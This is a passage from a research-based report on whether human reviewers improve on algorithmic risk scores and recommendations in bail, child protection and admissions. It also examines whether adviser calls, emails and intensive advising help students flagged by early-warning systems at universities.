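Bail judges know much more about a case than the software does, because they read about the alleged offence and often see the defendant. Even so, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random.

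The judges who beat the algorithm seem to have chosen better facts to act on. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in courts, describes a later version of the study that compared these judges with the others. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this did little to predict whether a defendant would miss court or commit an offence. The comparison covered only 62 judges, so it is suggestive at best. It fits the rule that outside information justifies an override only if it changes the likely outcome enough.

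Overrides can also harm one group more than another. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2019 paper by Alex Albright on a Kentucky bail reform that set a default based on risk scores. According to Albright, judges overrode low-risk scores more often for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention before trial. If advisers' false override rate were 2% for white students and 8% for Black students, an average across all students would not show the difference.

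The same reform shows that the form of the software's output affects judges' decisions. Before June 2011, judges in Kentucky could see a predicted risk for each defendant. The new policy added an explicit recommendation not to require money for release when the risk was low or moderate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. The estimate accounts for some judges probably having ignored the predictions before the reform.

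Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge by shifting some of the blame to its designers if a released defendant commits a crime. An adviser could have the same incentive to follow a recommendation. The instruction "Delay calculus" may be harder to override than the prediction "45% chance of passing", because an adviser who departs from the instruction may have to answer for a failure that could otherwise be blamed on the software.

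Some reviewers rarely override the software. *RisCanvi* is a tool in Catalonia, Spain, that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Its users agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to a figure cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, so they never have to form their own judgement.

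How often reviewers agree with the software limits how many of its errors they can correct, even if nobody knows which changes were right. These users changed 3.2% of assessments. If 10% of the assessments were wrong, they corrected at most 32% of the errors, and reached 32% only if every change corrected an error. A college can calculate its own limit by dividing its advisers' override rate by the software's likely error rate. A high override rate doesn't show that advisers catch most errors, because most of the overrides might be mistakes.

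Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, by contrast, see no evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and they report one study in which the scores' influence fell over time. Nearly all their evidence comes from the United States, where judges override scores often, so it doesn't conflict with the Spanish figure. How much people defer to software seems to vary greatly between workplaces.

The first randomised trial of a risk score in court covered 1,891 cases. Decisions made with the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they contained about as many errors of each kind as decisions made without it, so the score neither clearly helped nor clearly harmed. Grimon and Mills, whose own trial appears below, note that the court trial evaluated only one judge. An analysis of the same trial found that the score alone would have made more errors than the judge alone, which may be one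 reason seeing it didn't help.

### Child-protection workers who caught errors

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection in the United States. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, staff must quickly decide whether to send an investigator. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they see a risk score based on records about the family.

Some of those scores were wrong, and in a 2020 study Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues examined how the staff responded. According to Lee and colleagues, the study's main finding was that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. This result is the opposite of what Sele and Chugunova found, and the study comes close to directly testing whether reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

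This evidence doesn't show whether the overrides reduced errors overall. If 5% of scores are wrong, overrides reduce errors only when workers override wrong scores at more than 19 times the rate at which they override right ones. Workers could follow wrong scores much less often than right ones and still fall short of that ratio.

A 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues looked at racial differences in the same county. According to Lee and colleagues, the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20% between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. The workers' decisions reduced this to 9%, which shows that reviewers can narrow a gap as well as widen one. But a smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were more accurate, because workers could narrow it either by investigating fewer Black children who were safe or by missing more who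 were in danger. Both studies concern the same agency, so they support human review in general less strongly than studies from two different places would.

#### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning, read each report aloud and agreed whether to investigate. For a random half of the families, the team could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child.

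The score estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years. It drew mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new report. The workers knew this, and they had also trained on examples in which the score should not decide the matter. In one, the child had no history, but there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required them to investigate.

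Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17, though this difference narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which meets the standard (p = 0.046). When a fault hid the score from a team that should have seen it, the children's results were about the same as the comparison group's, which makes it more likely that the score caused the improvements.

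With the score, the teams chose different children to investigate, but they did not investigate more families or simply follow high scores. The share of investigated children found by the investigator to have injuries rose from about 6% to 11%, and later harm was lower among the children the teams left alone. When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned custody, siblings, and whether something in the family had changed. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new report fitted into it.

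Almost all of the score's benefits came from complicated cases, meaning reports where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital for a reason linked to maltreatment.

#### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that didn't. It therefore shows that the score helped the workers, but it doesn't directly show that the workers corrected the score. Testing that would have required a third group in which the algorithm made every decision, and the law did not allow it.

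Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had selected the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation, which is about the share that the teams investigated. They used the comparison group, in which workers had decided without the score. When the workers' decision matched the algorithm's, Grimon and Mills used the child's actual outcome. For children whom workers had investigated but the algorithm would not have selected, they assumed that not investigating would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the algorithm would have selected, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

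The teams with the score did better than this generous estimate for the algorithm under realistic assumptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The workers plausibly improved on the algorithm, but the trial did not prove it.

A second, more direct comparison covers children who had the highest possible score, 20, but whom the team decided not to investigate. These children later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average when teams could not see the score, but only about 0.1 more when teams could see it. The reviewers seem to have had good reasons when they disagreed with the score, though the group was small and the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.070).

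Following the algorithm alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children, without a clear gain in their safety. Workers who saw the score investigated fewer Black children with low scores than workers who did not see it. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of that difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that the software and its reviewers can each reduce bias in the other.

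### Admissions officers who saw different scores

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment whose setting is closest to student services. In the 2022 admissions cycle at a selective American university, they trained two models to predict which applicants the university would admit. The models used the same kinds of information from slightly different past years and were about equally accurate. Each gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10.

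The two scores differed by at least one point for 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers chose at random which score the admissions officers saw. If the officers relied on the score, applicants should have done better when the officers saw the higher one.

Applicants whose two scores disagreed had about a 4.4% chance of admission when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.21), and it did not grow steadily as the scores got further apart.

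The officers may have used the scores sensibly, treating a 6 and a 7 as much the same and relying on the rest of the application, including recommendation letters that the models did not have. If so, human review protected applicants from an arbitrary choice between two models.

The other reading is that the officers barely used the scores. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but this would have happened even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the researchers built the models to predict the university's own decisions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish the two readings. A third group of applications with no scores would have helped, since officers who ignore the scores should make the same decisions without them.

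The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect of up to about one percentage point. An effect of that size would be small as a share of all applications, but it would raise a 4% chance of admission by a quarter.

Neither reading shows that officers corrected errors, because a university assembling a varied class has no agreed list of the right people to admit. The second reading is more worrying for a college that buys an early-warning system. If advisers ignore the risk scores, they avoid passing on the software's errors but also lose the benefit of its correct predictions, so the college has paid for a system that has no effect.

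### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes down to whether reviewers knew something useful that the software didn't.

| Study | Reviewers | What they knew that the software didn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sele and Chugunova | Mostly students | Nothing about the pupil | Adjustments made predictions slightly worse |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Hiring and lending professionals | Nothing useful about the applicant | They followed fair and discriminatory advice equally |
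| Angelova and colleagues | Bail judges | Details of the case | 90% did worse than the algorithm when overriding it |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-protection staff | Details of the new report | They followed wrong scores less often |
| Grimon and Mills | Child-protection teams | Details of the new report | Children came to less harm when teams had the score |
| Lee and colleagues | Admissions officers | Recommendation letters and the university's priorities | Which score they saw made no clear difference |

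Reviewers without outside information did not improve on the software in either experiment. Most of the judges did badly even though they had plenty of outside information, so having that information is not enough.

The Colorado teams had an advantage over the judges because the division of labour was clear. The score summarised the past, and the workers judged the new report. They could hardly count the same fact twice, because the algorithm did not use the report. This fits the sales-forecasting experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which people made better use of an algorithm when they could see what data it used. A judge also receives many impressions that have little to do with the outcome, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a defendant's manner and the judge's own tiredness as examples.

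A 2024 meta-analysis of many experiments, by Vaccaro and colleagues, also supports this. Grimon and Mills summarise it as finding that people and algorithms together are more likely to outperform either alone when the people are better at the task than the algorithm and know where their advantage lies. The formula shows why both conditions matter. Reviewers who are more accurate than the software can help even if they ignore it, and reviewers who know where they have the advantage can limit their overrides to those cases.

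Grimon and Mills suggest that designers might leave some information out of the software so that reviewers keep a clear role. This makes sense for information the software can't use well, such as a conversation. But preserving the reviewer's role would be an odd reason to remove attendance data from an early-warning system, since advisers would then have to look up by hand what the software could have counted.

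Reviewers' authority to reject advice explains less than one might expect about how well they correct errors, because authority alone does not make their corrections right. Reviewers in nearly all of these studies had that authority, and staff in Allegheny County used it effectively even though they needed a supervisor's approval.

It is harder to tell whether giving reviewers more time would help. Judges often set bail within minutes, while about a quarter of the discussions in Colorado lasted 15 minutes or more. The score's benefits were concentrated in those long discussions, but the teams talked longer because the cases were difficult. The trial therefore has not shown that giving a reviewer 15 minutes instead of five would improve an ordinary decision.

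The evidence on group discussion is just as weak. A colleague can ask why someone wants to override a score, which might expose a poor reason. But all the Colorado teams worked in groups, so the trial has no individual reviewers for comparison. Larger teams showed some signs of making fairer decisions, but their decisions were not clearly better overall. Team size also varied from day to day, and not at random. A daily meeting of five advisers would be a large expense for a college to justify with this evidence.

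Feedback may matter more than either. In one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well when they learned immediately whether each prediction had been right. People in studies without this feedback were considerably less accurate. The professionals in the European experiment complained that they couldn't tell whether they or the AI had been right. EU Policy Lab's summary of that experiment, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. Without such data, few advisers could learn quickly from experience, because a student they leave off a list may not drop out until months later.

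### How much of this applies to advising

None of the reviewers in these studies was advising students. Sele and Chugunova's participants predicted pupils' test results but weren't responsible for any pupils, and the admissions officers were choosing applicants. The Georgia State study of advisers' notes did examine student advising, but we can't tell from it how often advisers corrected the software. The findings from other fields apply better to some kinds of automated recommendation than to others.

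Risk flags are the closest match to the child protection case. In both, the software summarises records, staff can't reach everyone, and the most important facts may be too recent to appear in the records. But the Colorado teams always had a new report from someone worried about the child, whereas advisers often have only the flag. Until they hear from the student or a lecturer, they know little more about the student than Sele and Chugunova's participants knew about the pupils, and they shouldn't expect to improve on the score by studying it.

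The Colorado teams could investigate only about 30% of cases, and an investigation can be intrusive and frightening for a family. An unnecessary call from an adviser is a much smaller burden, so advisers have less to gain from removing wrong flags than the child-protection workers had from avoiding needless investigations.

Research on predictions applies much less to chatbot answers and degree audits, which an adviser can check against written rules. An adviser who checks the catalogue should catch most of the software's errors and very rarely override a correct answer, even if the adviser's memory is less accurate than the software. But if a chatbot is right 98% of the time and an adviser's memory of the rules is right 95% of the time, an adviser who replaces the chatbot's answers from memory will make advice worse.

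The formula mostly doesn't apply to suggested majors, because nobody can say what share of the suggestions is wrong. The European experiment is still relevant, since its participants reproduced a preference for men that the researchers had warned them about. A college therefore can't assume that its advisers will correct a recommender that steers women away from engineering.

A college's own results could differ from all of these, so it needs to measure its advisers' catch rate and false override rate. Until then, it has the most reason to expect review to help when advisers can check a written rule or have recently learned something about the student that the software doesn't use.

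## Whether a conversation with an adviser helps flagged students

A conversation can help a student even when the adviser corrects no error. Suppose the software rightly flags a student as likely to leave, and the adviser discovers an unpaid bill and helps the student deal with it. The student may then stay, but the adviser's catch rate won't change because the software made no error. An adviser can also correct a bad recommendation and explain the correction well, and the student may still leave. A college therefore has to judge conversations by what happens to students afterwards.

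The trials described here mostly choose at random which students are offered help, then compare everyone in each group, including the students who never picked up the phone. Comparing students who spoke to an adviser with those who didn't would be misleading, because the ones who answer are probably coping better already.

### Gains at one university out of eleven

The Georgia State trial was part of a much larger experiment called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), which began in autumn 2016 at 11 large public universities in the United States. All the students came from low-income families or were among the first in their families to attend university. Half received only ordinary advising. The other half also had a specially trained adviser, who reviewed their degree plans, watched for alerts and contacted students without waiting to be asked. Most of these advisers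 started with 150 students or fewer.

*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports the results after six years. The ranges in the table come from the paper's standard errors and show roughly how far chance could have shifted each result.

| Universities | Students analysed | Graduated with ordinary advising | Graduated with intensive advising | Difference in points (95% range) |
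|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 10,037 | 70% | 70% | 0 (−2 to +2) |
| Georgia State | 964 | 61% | 68% | +7 (+1 to +13) |
| California, Riverside | 995 | 78% | 77% | −1 (−7 to +5) |

Across all 11 universities, the extra advising had no measurable effect on graduation rates, and the sample was large enough to rule out an average gain of more than about two percentage points. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the later years of the study, judges the trial well conducted in its review, *Long term follow up of a randomized controlled trial*. It also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after publishing two-year results.

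Results were better at Georgia State, where Schechtman and colleagues report that intensive advising produced an average gain of 0.16 in GPA and six more credits among its 1,037 students after four years. *Four Years Later*, published by the trial's evaluator, Ithaka S+R, reports that graduation had not improved at any of the universities by then. Georgia State's seven-percentage-point gain in graduation appeared only at six years and amounts to about one extra graduate for every 14 students in the programme.

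A success at one site out of 11 could be due to chance. Rossman and colleagues tested two outcomes at each university and counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant. With 22 tests, about two should pass that threshold by luck even if the programme has no effect, and two did. One was higher graduation at Georgia State (p = 0.018). The other was at Riverside, where the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled was five points lower with intensive advising (p = 0.060). That difference came largely from the small number of students still working towards a degree, 38 in the ordinary group and 20 in the intensive group.

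The Georgia State result is probably more than luck. Its p-value is well below the threshold, its students were already ahead on grades and credits two years earlier, and the university had developed the approach itself, so it was the place where the programme was most likely to work. But the best of 11 results tends to overstate the true effect, and a college that copies the programme shouldn't expect an effect of seven points. Rossman and colleagues also compare Georgia State with the other ten universities and find a difference of eight points, with a standard error below one point. That looks far too precise, because the Georgia State estimate alone has a standard error of three points.

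Nearly all of the gain at Georgia State went to Black students. Their graduation rate was 55% with ordinary advising and 70% with intensive advising, while the rates for other students were 68% and 69%. Rossman and colleagues suggest that Black students benefited partly because they received more of the programme. They had 23.3 recorded contacts with their advisers over four years, compared with 21.2 for other students, and were more likely to review their degree plan every year. Two extra contacts seem too few to account for such a large difference. Black students' much lower graduation rate under ordinary advising may matter more, because it left more room for improvement.

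The study is also slightly reassuring about steering. In spring 2020, 16% of Black students at Georgia State were majoring in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the same share as other students. This was also true within the intensive group.

### Why the other universities saw no gain

A light caseload wasn't enough to produce the result. Georgia State had already cut its ordinary caseload from 700 students per adviser to 300, and the trial's advisers had about 150 each. Most of the other universities also started at 150 or fewer. Six of them then lost advisers or other staff by the end of the second year, and the remaining advisers took on many more students. Georgia State also lost advisers but replaced them.

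Rossman and colleagues found that Georgia State's advisers did not contact students more often than advisers elsewhere, so the number of contacts doesn't explain the difference either. Rossman and colleagues think Georgia State's alerts and support services were better. At some of the other universities, the alert system wasn't ready until halfway through the programme. At others, the system didn't send advisers the information, so they had to search for it themselves. Those who didn't search often enough contacted students too late.

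Students elsewhere also had more than one adviser. Nine universities added the new adviser to the existing arrangements, and at eight of them students kept a main adviser in their own department. Those advisers questioned what the new ones were for. Students told the researchers they preferred to see the adviser they already had. At four universities, between a third and a half of the students had not met their new adviser in person after two years. At Georgia State, about 95% had met theirs in person in the first year.

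There is little evidence that each student should have a single adviser. One other university used the same model and saw no significant gain, but this wasn't a fair test because the university had only two of the three planned advisers for most of the project and its alert system was late.

How long the support lasted may also have mattered. Ten universities stopped after three years, when the federal grant ran out. Georgia State continued for six years according to most of the final report, although one passage puts the end of its programme in spring 2020, after four. The four-year report, also called *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Alamuddin and colleagues, 2021), describes early gains at Oregon State and Purdue that had faded by the end of the fourth year, the first without the extra advisers. The gains may have faded because students need continued support, but they would also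 have faded if they were partly luck.

All of these explanations were proposed after the results were known. Universities were not randomly assigned to have one adviser or two, or good alerts or poor ones, and Georgia State differed from the others in most of these respects at once.

The trial also tested several kinds of support together. Students in the intensive group got a degree plan, regular contact, follow-up on alerts and an adviser with more time. Students with ordinary advising at Georgia State got some of this too, because the university already used data to decide whom to contact. The comparison therefore shows the effect of providing more of all this support at once. It can't separate the effects of the software, the adviser's review of its output and the conversation with the student.

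The researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the review because no university had a group of students who received the software's recommendations without an adviser. The advisers' use of outside information makes it plausible that talking to students helped, but the seven points could also have come from better degree plans. Georgia State is therefore not proof that human review of automated advice raises graduation rates.

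### Giving advisers a risk score

In *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (2021), Plak and colleagues describe a randomised experiment at a large Dutch university. It tested the effect of giving more information to counsellors who were already talking to students, rather than adding conversations. An early-warning system showed the counsellors each first-year student's risk. The system accurately predicted which students were in danger, but counselling with its help didn't reduce dropout or improve academic performance.

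The paper suggests that counsellors may need more than a risk score, such as feedback they can act on and recommended responses. A risk score doesn't show what kind of help a student needs, so the right student can get the wrong help. The counsellors may also have already known who was struggling, in which case even a very accurate score would have added little.

A study of state schools in Wisconsin suggests something similar, though it concerns pupils and wasn't a randomised trial. Perdomo and colleagues used regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Pupils just on either side of the cut-off for a "high risk" label are much alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the label. According to Schechtman and colleagues, the study found only small effects. These were hard to explain because data on what the schools did for the pupils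 afterwards were missing.

### Phone calls to students who have stopped attending

Two English trials come closer to testing the effect of a conversation alone. The Centre for Transforming Access and Student Outcomes in Higher Education (TASO), a charity that funds research on what helps students, commissioned both, and universities ran them in autumn 2022.

Nottingham Trent University's software raises an alert when a student has no logins, library loans, attendance or building pass use for ten days in the first year, or 14 days in later years. TASO's *Final analysis report Learning analytics Randomised controlled trials (Nottingham Trent University)* (2023) reports on 2,207 students who triggered an alert. The university emailed 1,045 of them to say it would call, then made up to two attempts to phone each one. It emailed the other 1,162 to invite them to ask for a call.

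Only 50 students in the email group booked a call. In the automatic group, 41% of students spoke to someone, compared with 3% of those who had to ask. This matters for colleges that offer human help on request, because most students who had gone silent did not request it.

The extra conversations made no measurable difference. Over the next ten days, the two groups had average engagement ratings of 1.77 and 1.78 on a scale from 1 to 5. They attended 13% and 14% of their classes. In each group, 41% triggered another alert that term.

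After adjusting for differences between the groups, TASO estimated that automatic calls raised the short-term rating by 0.02, with a range of about −0.04 to +0.08. This average includes everyone in the group, most of whom never answered. If the whole effect came from answered calls, these figures allow for a gain of up to about 0.2 points among the students who answered. The calls may therefore have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

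The trial provides less evidence about longer-term effects. As a condition of ethical approval, the university had to phone any student in the email group who triggered a second alert, so by the start of the next term many students in both groups had been due a call. An administrative error on one day in November also gave 170 students the wrong treatment, though the results hardly changed when TASO excluded them.

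Sheffield Hallam University ran a cleaner comparison with fewer students. TASO's *Final analysis report Learner analytics Randomised Controlled Trial (Sheffield Hallam University)* (2023) covers 514 flagged students on business, law and management courses. Every student received the same email about available support. The university also texted half of them that a call was coming, and then phoned them.

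Its main measure was the share of a student's engagement scores that were red, the worst of three colours. By week 9 of term, this was 58% in both groups. By week 12, it was 47% for the students whom staff had tried to phone and 45% for the rest. TASO also estimated that, for students who would answer a call, the call raised the share by half a percentage point, with a range from about seven points lower to eight points higher, so a moderate benefit is still possible. A newly trained caller made the first round of calls, and the second round took place during week 9, which left almost no time for it to affect the main result.

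TASO's summary page describes both trials as comparing an email with an email followed by a call. That is roughly right for Sheffield Hallam, apart from the text message. But at Nottingham Trent, the two groups received different emails, and students in both could have a call. That trial tested whether the university should phone students without being asked. Neither trial had a group that was not contacted, so neither shows whether an email and a call together are better than no contact.

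Curtin University in Perth, Australia, tried to find out how much support is enough. *Post-trial review report* (Ho, Carson and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 901 business students identified as academically at risk were randomly divided into four groups of about 225. One group got no extra support, and the others got light, medium or intensive support. The pass rates, in that order, were 89%, 90%, 90% and 91%, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

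Even with more students, the data could hardly have settled the question. Staff were supposed to step in when a student failed an assignment, but only 57 of the 313 assessments had final marks by week 10, close to the last date for leaving a course. The researchers also lost track of students who withdrew, so the pass rates cover only those who stayed. If support persuades a struggling student to withdraw in time to avoid a fee, the pass rate among the rest goes up even though nobody has learned more. Ho and colleagues rightly treat the trial as inconclusive.

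The control group's failure rate was 11%, nearly double the faculty's usual 6%, so the flagged students were at higher risk. But 89% of the control group passed with no extra help, so even a perfect programme could have changed the result for only about one flagged student in nine.

### Automated messages without an adviser

If phone calls add so little to an email, a college might consider sending only the email. *Improving student wellbeing using analytics* (TASO, 2026) reports three British trials of automated messages that told students where to find support. No adviser followed up the messages as part of the trials.

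| University | What the trial compared | Flagged students | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Anglia | An email of about 100 words with one of about 700 | 1,213 | No difference in attendance |
| Staffordshire | A notification in the university's app with no notification | 660 | No significant difference in attendance or logins |
| Northumbria | Emails triggered by a wellbeing survey or by a dropout-risk score with no email | 692 by survey, 421 by score | No significant difference in requests for support |

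The East Anglia trial tested the wording of the email, not whether to send one. More students clicked a link to confirm that they had read the short version (28%) than the long one (8%), but the short version didn't improve attendance. A college therefore can't tell from clicks alone whether a message gets more students to class.

A trial at Staffordshire University compared first-year students who were sent a notification with those who were not. All had attended less than 60% of their classes in the previous two weeks. Students who got the notification were no more likely to use support services. There was weak evidence that they were more likely to move to the university's next level of support, which is for students whose low engagement persists. Because of a data error, some students did not get their second notification, so the trial probably understates any effect of the notifications.

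TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (Northumbria University, Newcastle)* (2026) gives the most detail. The university sent one email in October 2024 and then counted how many students referred themselves for counselling or online self-help. The estimated effects were tiny, about 0.4 percentage points. But fewer students than expected met the threshold for a targeted email, and the trial could have detected only a moderate effect, which a single email was unlikely to have. The result gives no reason to expect much from such emails, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit, which might be worthwhile because they cost almost nothing to send.

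The kind of help offered may matter. In Northumbria's own analysis, 9.0% of flagged students whose email pointed them to one-to-one support registered for counselling, compared with 5.9% of those whose email pointed to the self-help website (p = 0.07). Students were assigned to the emails at random, but the difference narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Staff warned that they couldn't meet the demand without more resources if such emails brought many more students forward.

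#### Two flags that find different students

In the Northumbria trial, the university could flag a student in two ways. One was a score below 50 on the WHO-5, a five-question survey about how people have felt over the past two weeks, which students filled in when they enrolled. The other was a predicted chance below 75% of continuing their studies, which the software calculated from attendance, logins and other records. Together, the methods flagged 3,093 of the 13,122 students in the trial, but only 261 students, or 8% of those flagged, appeared on both lists.

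The overlap between the two lists is barely more than chance would produce. The survey flagged 2,086 students and the software flagged 1,268. If the two were unrelated, about 202 students would still have appeared on both lists. The software flagged 12.5% of the students with low wellbeing and 9.1% of the others.

The small overlap is good evidence that a dropout-risk score is a poor way to find unhappy students, and a college shouldn't use it for that. But it isn't evidence about how well the score predicts dropout, so the technical report doesn't support the broader conclusion that Wonkhe, a British higher-education news site, drew: that the software was finding "the wrong people". The survey measures how students feel, while the software predicts whether they will stay. A student can be miserable and still attend every lecture, or happy and about to leave for a job. The two measurements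 also came weeks apart.

In the East Anglia trial, the university assigned 3,631 students to the two groups before anyone knew their attendance, and about a third of them attended less than 60% of their classes. The same article wrongly states that all of them did, but it is right that none of the three trials found a measurable effect on engagement or on the use of support services.

TASO points out that money problems or academic difficulties may cause both low wellbeing and low attendance. In that case, an email about counselling directs even a correctly flagged student to the wrong service.

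### How much contact, and for which students

A single call or message to a student who has stopped taking part probably won't bring them back. The trials are consistent on this, but they mostly followed students for weeks rather than years, and none compared a call with no contact at all. The best evidence for a real gain comes from only one university, where alerts and support services already worked and an adviser stayed responsible for about 150 students over several years. The gain there was mostly among Black students.

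Other evidence also favours longer relationships. Ho and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Sneyers and De Witte in which mentoring by academic staff improved retention by 8% and graduation by 5%. Wonkhe describes a coaching scheme at Leeds Trinity University that offered students from ethnic minorities up to six one-to-one sessions. These students reported handing in work earlier and going to more lectures. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the scheme had money for only 30 students and its evaluation was not a randomised trial, so those who took up coaching may already have been more willing to change.

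TASO interviewed two students and three staff at East Anglia, who gave some reasons why one conversation may not be enough. One student, who had spoken once to a wellbeing adviser, said the call was meant for immediate problems, while theirs were academic and long-standing. The other didn't want to discuss personal difficulties with a stranger. A member of staff who had held around 500 meetings with students estimated that only about half of those who promised to re-engage did so. So few interviews can suggest explanations but not show how common they are.

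Timing may be part of the problem too. Nottingham Trent called students only after they had been absent for at least ten days. East Anglia sent its emails in week 7, based on attendance in the first five weeks. One student there said that after missing the first two weeks, "you start to feel like you can't attend anymore." Earlier calls might help more, but they would also go to many students who were about to return anyway, and no trial here compared early calls with late ones.

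A conversation is most likely to change the outcome when the adviser can do something about the problem. If a student is about to lose their courses over a small debt, a sympathetic conversation won't keep them enrolled. Georgia State has a separate programme that monitors students' accounts and automatically pays off balances of up to $2,500, with no conversation needed. Rossman and colleagues report that an evaluation found that it shortened the time students took to graduate. An adviser is more useful when nobody knows what is wrong, or when the right choice depends on the student's own plans.

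### Why students may value a call that changes nothing measurable

Students often liked the help even where it had no effect on results. In the 2019 survey for the MAAPS trial, students with intensive advising rated their overall satisfaction at 4.1, compared with 3.7 for the others, and felt better able to find their way around the university. Fewer than 8% of students responded, with women and students with high grades more likely to do so, but focus groups had similar findings. In the phone-call trials, TASO found that students liked how personal the call was because it felt like "the university cared". In an earlier pilot at Sheffield Hallam with 228 students, only 6% thought the call was of no use at all.

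These findings are compatible with the trials. An engagement rating counts logins and library loans, so it doesn't measure whether a student felt less alone or learned that a hardship fund exists. Some students may not use what they heard until months later, after the researchers have stopped collecting data. The students who gave feedback were also probably the ones who had appreciated the call, while those who ignored it were included in the attendance figures but not interviewed.

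A college can reasonably phone students who have disappeared because it wants to know that they are safe, or because students appreciate the call. These reasons are different from improving retention, and the college should be clear about which one it is relying on. Asking students whether the call felt caring makes sense if the purpose was to show concern, but their gratitude isn't evidence that the call helped keep them enrolled.

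Some students dislike the attention. One at Staffordshire was angry at being watched, and many at Curtin objected to being called "academically at-risk", which put them off taking part. An adviser can avoid some of this by leaving the label out. For example, the adviser can say, "I noticed you haven't been in class for two weeks, is everything all right?", which gives the student the reason for the call and a chance to explain.

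## Should an adviser discuss every recommendation with the student?

Most colleges shouldn't require advisers to discuss every automated recommendation with the student. At an average caseload, the discussions would take about half of an adviser's working time, and most would concern advice that was already right. No law requires these discussions. But the arguments for them justify a narrower rule, under which an adviser must discuss any recommendation that would be hard to undo and staff must contact any student who shows signs of distress.

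### What a discussion could uncover

The best argument for discussing every recommendation is that nobody knows in advance which ones a conversation would change. Suppose a course planner recommends three early morning classes to a student who has just started working nights. The student may not realise that the planner has no record of the job, and the adviser has no particular reason to ask. A rule for choosing which recommendations to discuss would probably leave this one out, because it relies on the same records as the planner.

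Much of this information would come out in a single conversation, though. A student who works nights needs to mention it only once, whichever recommendation the adviser is discussing. If advisers must discuss every recommendation separately, a student with four recommendations has four conversations, which may bring up mostly the same facts. Software can also prompt students for some facts, as Korea University's system does before it answers a question about degree requirements.

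A discussion also gives the student a chance to object. Some students who would never complain in writing will say in a meeting that a plan doesn't suit them. Meeting the student makes one adviser answerable for the advice, because an adviser who has gone through the plan with the student can't easily blame the software later.

Discussing every recommendation works only if the adviser checks the plan. If the adviser has 15 minutes and never opens the catalogue, the student may leave wrongly believing that someone has confirmed it. The student's agreement isn't good evidence that the plan is sound, either. Arkansas State University's *The Rise of AI in Academic Advising* describes an October 2025 poll of 412 American students who use AI for academic or administrative help. Thirty percent had used AI to understand a college policy after indicating that they already understood it. A college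 can make someone answerable with less effort by naming the office responsible for each kind of recommendation, recording what the software recommended, and giving students an easy way to object.

Requiring advisers to discuss risk flags could harm students. The adviser would have to explain that software predicts the student will fail or leave, and many students at Curtin University disliked being called "at-risk". The adviser could avoid the label by asking only about, say, two weeks of absences, but the student can't contest a prediction that nobody has mentioned. Asking about the absences is enough if the flag leads only to an offer of help. But the student needs to know about the prediction and be able to challenge it if they could lose a place on a course because of it.

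#### Routine questions that hide a serious problem

A student who asks for the withdrawal deadline may be ill, in debt or about to leave. Jiang and colleagues cite Burns Crookston, who wrote an influential account of advising as a form of teaching, as saying that the problem a student presents is often only a symptom of a deeper one. One adviser in their AdvisorX study said that staff might have no way to reach some undergraduates without advising sessions. If a chatbot answers every simple question, the student may lose a reason to start the conversation in which the real problem would have come up.

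The strongest argument for discussing every recommendation is that a student who asks a simple question may be in serious trouble, but finding these students this way takes a lot of time. Suppose 1,000 students ask about a deadline, and 20 of them are in serious trouble. Talking with each student for 15 minutes takes 250 hours. If half of the 20 tell the adviser what is wrong, the college has spent 25 hours for each student it found.

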